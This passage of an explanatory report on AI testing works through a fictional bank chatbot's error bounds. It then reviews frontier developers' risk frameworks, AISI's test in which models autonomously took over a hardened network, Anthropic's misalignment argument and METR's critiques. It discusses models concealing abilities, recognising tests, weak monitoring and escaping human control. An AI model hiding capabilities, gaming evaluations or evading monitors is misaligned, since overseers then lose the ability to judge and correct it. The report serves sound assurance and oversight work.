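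The kit draws on work by the Global AI Assurance Sandbox and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and on consultations with more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google and Singtel. Its case studies show that testers have used at least some of its methods on real systems. In early December 2026 the kit was less than two months old, too recent for anyone to have compared incident rates between firms that follow it and firms that don't.

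#### Risks that no test yet measures

*Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood* (Young, 2026) quotes Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, as saying that the risks of agents are "honestly not completely well understood". If she is right, any list of tests for agents will have gaps. NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a proposed standard for TEVV also acknowledges that an organisation cannot turn every requirement into a testable criterion, and that some characteristics of language-model systems may be impossible to establish with complete certainty.

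This is a serious objection to any design in which an organisation releases a system because its test results are good. A risk with no test has no score, so the organisation can easily overlook it when deciding whether to release the system.

Part of NIST's answer in the outline is to use other evaluation methods. Testing, in the strict sense of a specified, repeatable procedure, is only one of many. The bank could interview customers about whether they understood the chatbot's answers, although interviews are more subjective than counting errors.

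Risk management can also limit the damage an agent does when its failure rate is unknown. If the bank caps its agent's refunds at £2,000 a day in total, and enforces the cap outside the agent, it can lose at most £2,000 a day through wrongful refunds, even if nobody foresaw how the agent would go wrong. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Agentic AI systems in the real world* reports that a speaker from IBM told an industry event that most of IBM's clients in the region seemed keen on agents that carry out several steps and use tools, but were limiting their autonomy. This is probably wise until there are better tests. However, such limits make an agent less useful, and the cap on refunds would not stop it from disclosing a customer's address.

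### The bank's decision before release

The fictional bank goes back to its original chatbot, which only answers questions. Its testers hold 600 conversations representative of what customers will ask and find no serious errors. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/600 = 0.5%. At 100,000 conversations a year, that allows up to 500 serious errors, ten times the bank's tolerance.

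The chatbot's true error rate could be far lower than this, such as 0.01%, or 10 errors a year. But the bank decided to release the chatbot only if it had good evidence that it would make no more than 50 errors a year, and 600 tests cannot provide that. The bank can run more tests or add a control.

**More tests.** With 6,000 conversations and no serious errors, the bound falls to 3/6,000 = 0.05%, or 50 errors a year. But a good chatbot may not pass. Even one with a true serious-error rate of 0.01% has only a 55% chance of completing 6,000 conversations without a serious error. The bank could instead allow one error, but it would then need about 9,500 conversations to get the same bound. It should choose between these plans before testing begins.

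In **a review step**, a person checks each answer before the customer sees it. If reviewers catch 90% of serious errors, at most 10% of the 500 would get through, which is again 50. The bank needs evidence for the 90%. One outcome in NIST's Map function is that organisations define, assess and document their human oversight processes. The bank could assess this one by planting wrong answers in the reviewers' work without telling them. If they catch all 30 planted errors, the upper bound on the share they miss is 3/30, or 10%.

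This calculation multiplies two upper bounds that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%. To be 95% confident of the combined result, the bank could set each bound at 97.5% confidence. That would take about 740 clean conversations instead of 600, and 37 planted errors instead of 30. The planted errors also need to be about as hard to notice as real ones. If they are easier, the test will overestimate how well the reviewers catch real errors.

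The choice between tests and review depends partly on staff time. At three minutes each, running and marking 6,000 test conversations takes 300 hours. At one minute each, reviewing 100,000 real conversations a year takes about 1,670 hours. Testing therefore takes less time unless the bank has to run the tests more than five times a year. Review also makes customers wait, but reviewers may catch kinds of error that the tests don't cover.

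For a small firm, however, reviewing every answer is more practical than extensive testing. A credit union with 1,000 conversations a year that wants the same error rate of 0.05% would also need 6,000 clean tests, equivalent to six years of conversations, because the number of tests depends on the error rate and not on the firm's size. Reviewing every answer would take about 17 hours a year. The credit union would still need to check that its reviewers catch mistakes, but it could protect its customers without a large testing budget.

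Neither option helps much if the test conversations are unrepresentative. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) describes TEVV as a tradition that aims to give bounds or guarantees on performance, and notes that it requires a deep understanding of the system, which people often lack for general-purpose AI. The bank can make its task easier by restricting the chatbot to a short list of subjects. It can then sample questions from its call-centre records and compare them with the list. It would be much harder to assemble a representative sample of everything people might ask an unrestricted chatbot.

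### Records behind each step

The bank chooses the review step and releases the chatbot. The calculation depends on several facts that the bank has to document, and AI Verify has process checks for most of them:

| Step | What the bank keeps | AI Verify check |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to test | An impact assessment that identifies costly wrong answers as the main risk | Safety 4.2.1 |
| Set the tolerance | A memo giving the limit of 50 and the reasons, with a date before the first test | Safety 4.7.1 |
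| Approve the release | The test report, the results for planted errors and a plan for halting the chatbot | Safety 4.3.1 |
| Monitor the answers | Logs of each answer and of what the reviewer decided | Reproducibility 3.4.1 |
| Hear about missed errors | A way for customers to report harm | Transparency 1.6.1 |
| Respond to failures | An incident plan, with staff ready to take over | Safety 4.5.2 |
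| Update the model | A record of the risks of the update and the new test results | Security 5.12.1 |

The date on the memo is the bank's best evidence that it didn't choose the limit to fit the results. That evidence would be stronger if the risk committee approved the memo and the developers couldn't change it.

AI Verify's technical tests are not enough to establish how often the chatbot makes costly mistakes. The bank would have to define a seriously wrong answer itself and write its own test conversations. It could use the January starter kit's advice on testing for inaccuracy.

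### After the release

In the first 20,000 conversations, 14 serious errors reach customers. At that pace, 70 would reach them in a year, above the limit of 50, so the bank has to act.

With 14 errors in 20,000 conversations, the bank has used 28% of its yearly allowance in 20% of the year's conversations. This could be bad luck. At exactly the tolerated rate, the bank would expect 10 errors, and there is about a one in seven chance of seeing 14 or more. The 95% confidence interval for the annual figure runs from 38 to 117, so the true rate could still be acceptable. But if the bank waits for another 20,000 conversations, it can expect about 14 more customers to get a seriously wrong answer. The count also includes only the errors the bank knows about, so if customers report half of all errors, the actual pace is 140 a year.

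Before the release, the bank could have set two triggers for every 20,000 conversations: an investigation at 11 errors and a shutdown at 20. At the tolerated error rate, the chatbot would reach 11 errors about 42% of the time, which is acceptable if the investigation takes only a few days. It would reach 20 only about 0.3% of the time, so a shutdown would almost certainly be justified. With 14 errors, the bank would start an investigation but would not have to switch the chatbot off at once.

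The logs can show which part of the original calculation was wrong. Here are two possible explanations for the same 14 errors:

| | Review is weaker than expected | Chatbot is worse than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors before review | 35 | 140 |
| Reviewers caught | 21 (60%) | 126 (90%) |
| Reached customers | 14 | 14 |
| Error rate before review | 0.175% | 0.7% |

In the first case, the chatbot is within the 0.5% bound from the tests, but reviewers catch far fewer errors than the 90% the bank had relied on. More tests of the chatbot would waste money. The bank should find out whether the reviewers are tired, rushed or too trusting, and repeat the planted-error exercise after making changes.

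In the second case, the reviewers are doing what the bank expected, but the chatbot makes more mistakes than the tests suggested. Suppose 110 of the 140 errors are about a mortgage that the bank launched after the tests and that came up in only 1,000 of the conversations. The original result was accurate for the questions customers asked at the time. NIST notes in its outline that evaluation results are generally time-bound, particularly for AI. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) similarly argues that governance should rest on ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests.

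The bank sends mortgage questions to its staff while it corrects the chatbot. Of the 14 errors that reached customers, 11 were about the mortgage. The other three are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest a rate of about 15 a year, which is well within the limit.

The bank needs new evidence before it lets the chatbot answer mortgage questions again. It expects 5,000 conversations a year about the mortgage and sets aside 10 of its 50 tolerated errors for them. If reviewers catch 90% of serious errors, the chatbot can make at most 100 in those conversations, a rate of 2%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is no higher than 2% takes 150 test conversations about the mortgage without a failure. The bank would also need to plant some mortgage errors in the conversations reviewers check, since people who are good at spotting a wrong fee may not notice a wrong repayment term.

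## Evidence from outside review: frontier developers' tests and risk decisions

The fictional bank can release its chatbot, count the errors and adjust, but a company that fears its next model could help someone attack a power grid can't wait for the first few attacks. The developers of the most capable models, often called frontier developers, therefore treat a model's capabilities as an early sign of risk, testing what it could do and choosing safeguards based on the results. They also write most of the criteria themselves, which is one reason outsiders have begun to review their tests and conclusions.

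### From a threshold to a release decision

A frontier safety framework usually starts with a capability threshold, a description of an ability that would make severe harm much more likely. The developer tests whether a model has that ability. If it does, or if the developer cannot tell, the model needs stronger safeguards. The developer then decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

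OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

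Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on showing that a model is below Critical. If OpenAI had waited for proof that the model was Critical, a weak test would have been enough to avoid the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 3, the company publishes periodic Risk Reports in which it argues for an overall rating of each risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised version 3 for dropping the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus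 Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and allows a safety margin. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

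| | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical capability levels | Thresholds for particular risks, such as automated AI research | Risk tiers for each risk, based mainly on capabilities |
| Evidence | Capability evaluations, some by outside testers | A written argument from tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models | Evaluations and other evidence, normally including independent external evaluators |
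| Safeguards | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Part of the argument that the risk is low | Whatever makes the risk acceptable |
| Who decides on release | OpenAI | Anthropic | The developer, which sends a report on the model to the EU's AI Office |

All three designs let the developer decide exactly where to set the threshold, as NIST's framework does with risk tolerance. Under the code, a public authority also receives the developer's reasoning.

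### A UK test of OpenAI's Critical rating

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test uses a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

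| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The change since spring is large. AISI reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier AISI test on a small, weakly defended network, and that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

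AISI said the new results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the second condition in OpenAI's definition well, because the network was hardened, nobody helped the models, and they found routes that AISI had not intentionally created. According to Constantin, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released it as Critical about a week later. The published results confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already given, although the company may have seen them earlier.

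GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% lower bound of about 78% on its success rate, but only for this network. The evidence is more mixed for the first condition in OpenAI's definition, which concerns "many" real systems. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but on none in the top category. The difficulty labels are probably rough, since the model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. OpenAI's definition requires only one of the two conditions, so Irregular's results don't contradict the rating.

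Failures are harder to interpret than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but it may lack the ability or may have needed a different setup to show it. A success on a fair test demonstrates the ability, so capability tests are usually better at showing that a model has crossed a threshold than that it has not.

### From the test to risk in real use

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test and warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

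Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring capability, because anyone who bypasses them or steals the model gets whatever it can do without them. The absence of defenders matters more for a company estimating its own risk. An attack that takes 15 hours gives security staff time to notice it, so a well-monitored network should be harder to take over, but AISI's results can't be used to estimate how much harder.

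Estimating the risk to real companies also requires knowing how many people try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards stop them and how much damage a successful attack does. On safeguards, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to get around its rules on cyber assistance, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four-fifths. But the Astra models always took over Zero Energy, while Sol never did. Each request that gets through could now help an attacker far more, so a higher refusal rate does not by itself mean lower risk.

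The 8.5% is also not an estimate for real attackers, who can adapt their requests after a refusal. OpenAI uses other safeguards against them, such as stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk.

Attackers can also use other models, and OpenAI's refusals have no effect on an open model that an attacker runs on their own computer. NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and attributes the lower cost of these attacks partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. If open models reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, the AISI result will be a better guide to the danger than it is now, because nobody will be able to ensure that the safeguards stay on.

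NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) called on organisations to reassess their risk on the day AISI published its results. NCSC's advice to IT teams includes exposing fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is a reasonable use of a capability test even without a precise estimate of the probability of an attack, because exposing fewer systems is worthwhile over a wide range of probabilities.

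### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

AISI could observe directly whether a model took over a network, but no test can show as directly that a model will not cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic instead uses a chain of eight claims to argue for rating this risk "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

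The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. The second is that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about has low expected harm. The third is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Later claims cover misalignment that appears only in some situations and whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

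Four arguments support the third claim. They are based on earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic says that two of the arguments make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could still justify "very unlikely". Four independent pieces of evidence that each halved the probability would reduce it to a sixteenth. But if one mistake could undermine all four, the probability might fall by little more than half.

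Anthropic acknowledges that it may be making one mistake of this kind by underestimating how often models recognise tests. It also says that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it thinks, and that their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

### METR's review of the argument

On 20 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models with human intentions.

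The reason matters because capabilities are improving. Here are two ways to reach the same low risk, with invented figures:

| | Low because the model is not capable enough | Low because the model is well aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has a dangerous aim | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it could carry out the aim | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that safeguards fail to stop it | 50% | 50% |
| Risk now | 0.05% | 0.05% |
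| Risk from an equally aligned, fully capable successor | 5% | 0.05% |

In the first case, the risk could rise a hundredfold even if alignment and safeguards stayed the same. A company that relied on the current rating when releasing the next model would repeat the mistake of the logistics firm that relied on tests of office applicants.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Reviewers can consistently agree with a risk rating while rejecting much of the evidence for it. Methods that would miss a high risk can still produce a correct low rating, and reviewers who have other reasons to think the risk is low may accept that rating and still want better methods.

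The review was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. For its March review of a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of the model and some preliminary results from unreleased tests. Still, the internal version that METR saw in October contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

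Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and its feedback led to only minor changes that left the conclusions intact, so this review was probably not softened much. However, the veto makes a series of reviews harder to judge because the least favorable ones may be missing, as with New York's bias audits.

The nearest thing to a public reply from Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), came five days before the review. In it, the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. This addresses the complaint about access but not the criticism of the evidence, and better access could just as easily reveal more problems as fewer.

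### More access, but less published evidence

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research and development, meaning AI that does the work of AI researchers or other scientists. The concern is that AI could speed up its own improvement until people lose the ability to keep it safe. A company can test for this ability by giving a model research tasks, but Anthropic's best tests of this kind have saturated. Its models score so high that the tests can no longer show how close the models are to the threshold. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on other evidence, such as surveys of its staff.

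In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report, in which Anthropic had rated this risk as very low. METR found that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

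The August report led to a sharper disagreement. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

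An estimate of 1.97 is so close to the limit of 2 that ordinary measurement error could put the true figure on either side. As METR suggested, "roughly two" would have been more informative. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. OpenAI had treated Astra as potentially Critical because of a similar possibility. A developer that wants an early warning should do the same, because waiting until it is sure that a model has crossed the threshold will delay the warning.

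Alongside that review, METR published a broader study of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had a high level of access to unpublished data and could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

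That is a legitimate reason, particularly since publishing a way to accelerate AI research could increase the risk under review. But it means readers have to trust METR's judgement on the point where they would most like to check it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator could have read it differently. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least see where the published argument is incomplete.

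### The US testing framework and the accord

The US government has its own voluntary tests of whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks, ideally run before a model's release (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the testing framework, and the White House said on 3 August that it was complete. The White House did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

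The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed cyber test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But the government could still publish the abilities it tests for and the result that would cause concern, just as a school exam board can publish the syllabus and pass mark while keeping the questions private until the day. AISI disclosed the conditions of its test and the results for each model, so a government body can evidently release that much about a dangerous capability.

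Anthropic reports that it and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators so far are METR, SecureBio and Accenture. A company that hires an auditor before standards for the work exist may choose one poorly suited to applying them.

### What an auditor can conclude

How much an audit means to outsiders depends on whether they can see both the criteria and the evidence:

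| Criteria and evidence | Example | What the auditor can conclude | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own criteria, with criteria and results public | OpenAI's Critical threshold and AISI's test | Whether the results fit the definition | The reasoning, and whether the threshold is in a sensible place |
| The company's own criteria, with much of the evidence private | METR's work on research acceleration at Anthropic | Whether the company's rating is reasonable | The auditor's conclusion and part of the reasoning |
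| A government's secret criteria | The US cyber tests | Whether the model met the criteria, if the auditor may see them | Very little, even if the government announces a pass |

In the third case, "passed" could mean that a model failed at every attack or that it succeeded at fewer than half. Participation is also voluntary, so a developer with a worrying result in its own tests could decline to take part. Unless the government names the participants, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a company declined or its results are secret.

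A different problem arises when the company under audit writes the criteria. An auditor may truthfully confirm that a model is below a threshold that was set too high or has since been changed. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. A company can have good reasons for such a change, such as finding that a definition was impossible to measure. An auditor should still apply both the old and new thresholds and report both results. If a model crosses only the old one, the company's reasons for the change deserve as much scrutiny as the test.

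Auditors also need freedom to criticise the criteria. If Anthropic had asked METR only whether its Risk Report contained every required section, METR could have answered "yes" without mentioning any weakness in the argument. Anthropic's requirements that evaluators not own shares in the company or depend on it financially help protect this freedom. Accreditation, as in Singapore, could show that an auditor is competent, but it would not set a threshold where one is missing.

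In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She also points out that companies may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

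She is right that no auditor can yet certify a frontier model as safe the way an accountant certifies a set of accounts. But even without settled methods, METR found a miscounted survey answer, weaker monitoring than the public evidence suggested, and an estimate very close to 2. Such reviews can correct a company's claims even when they can't provide a reliable number to replace them.

Developers could make the claims easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would change their conclusions. For example, before its next report, Anthropic could write down which monitoring failures or test results would raise its misalignment rating from "low" to "moderate", and give METR a dated copy. METR could then compare the new evidence with that statement, even if Anthropic withheld some details from the public version.
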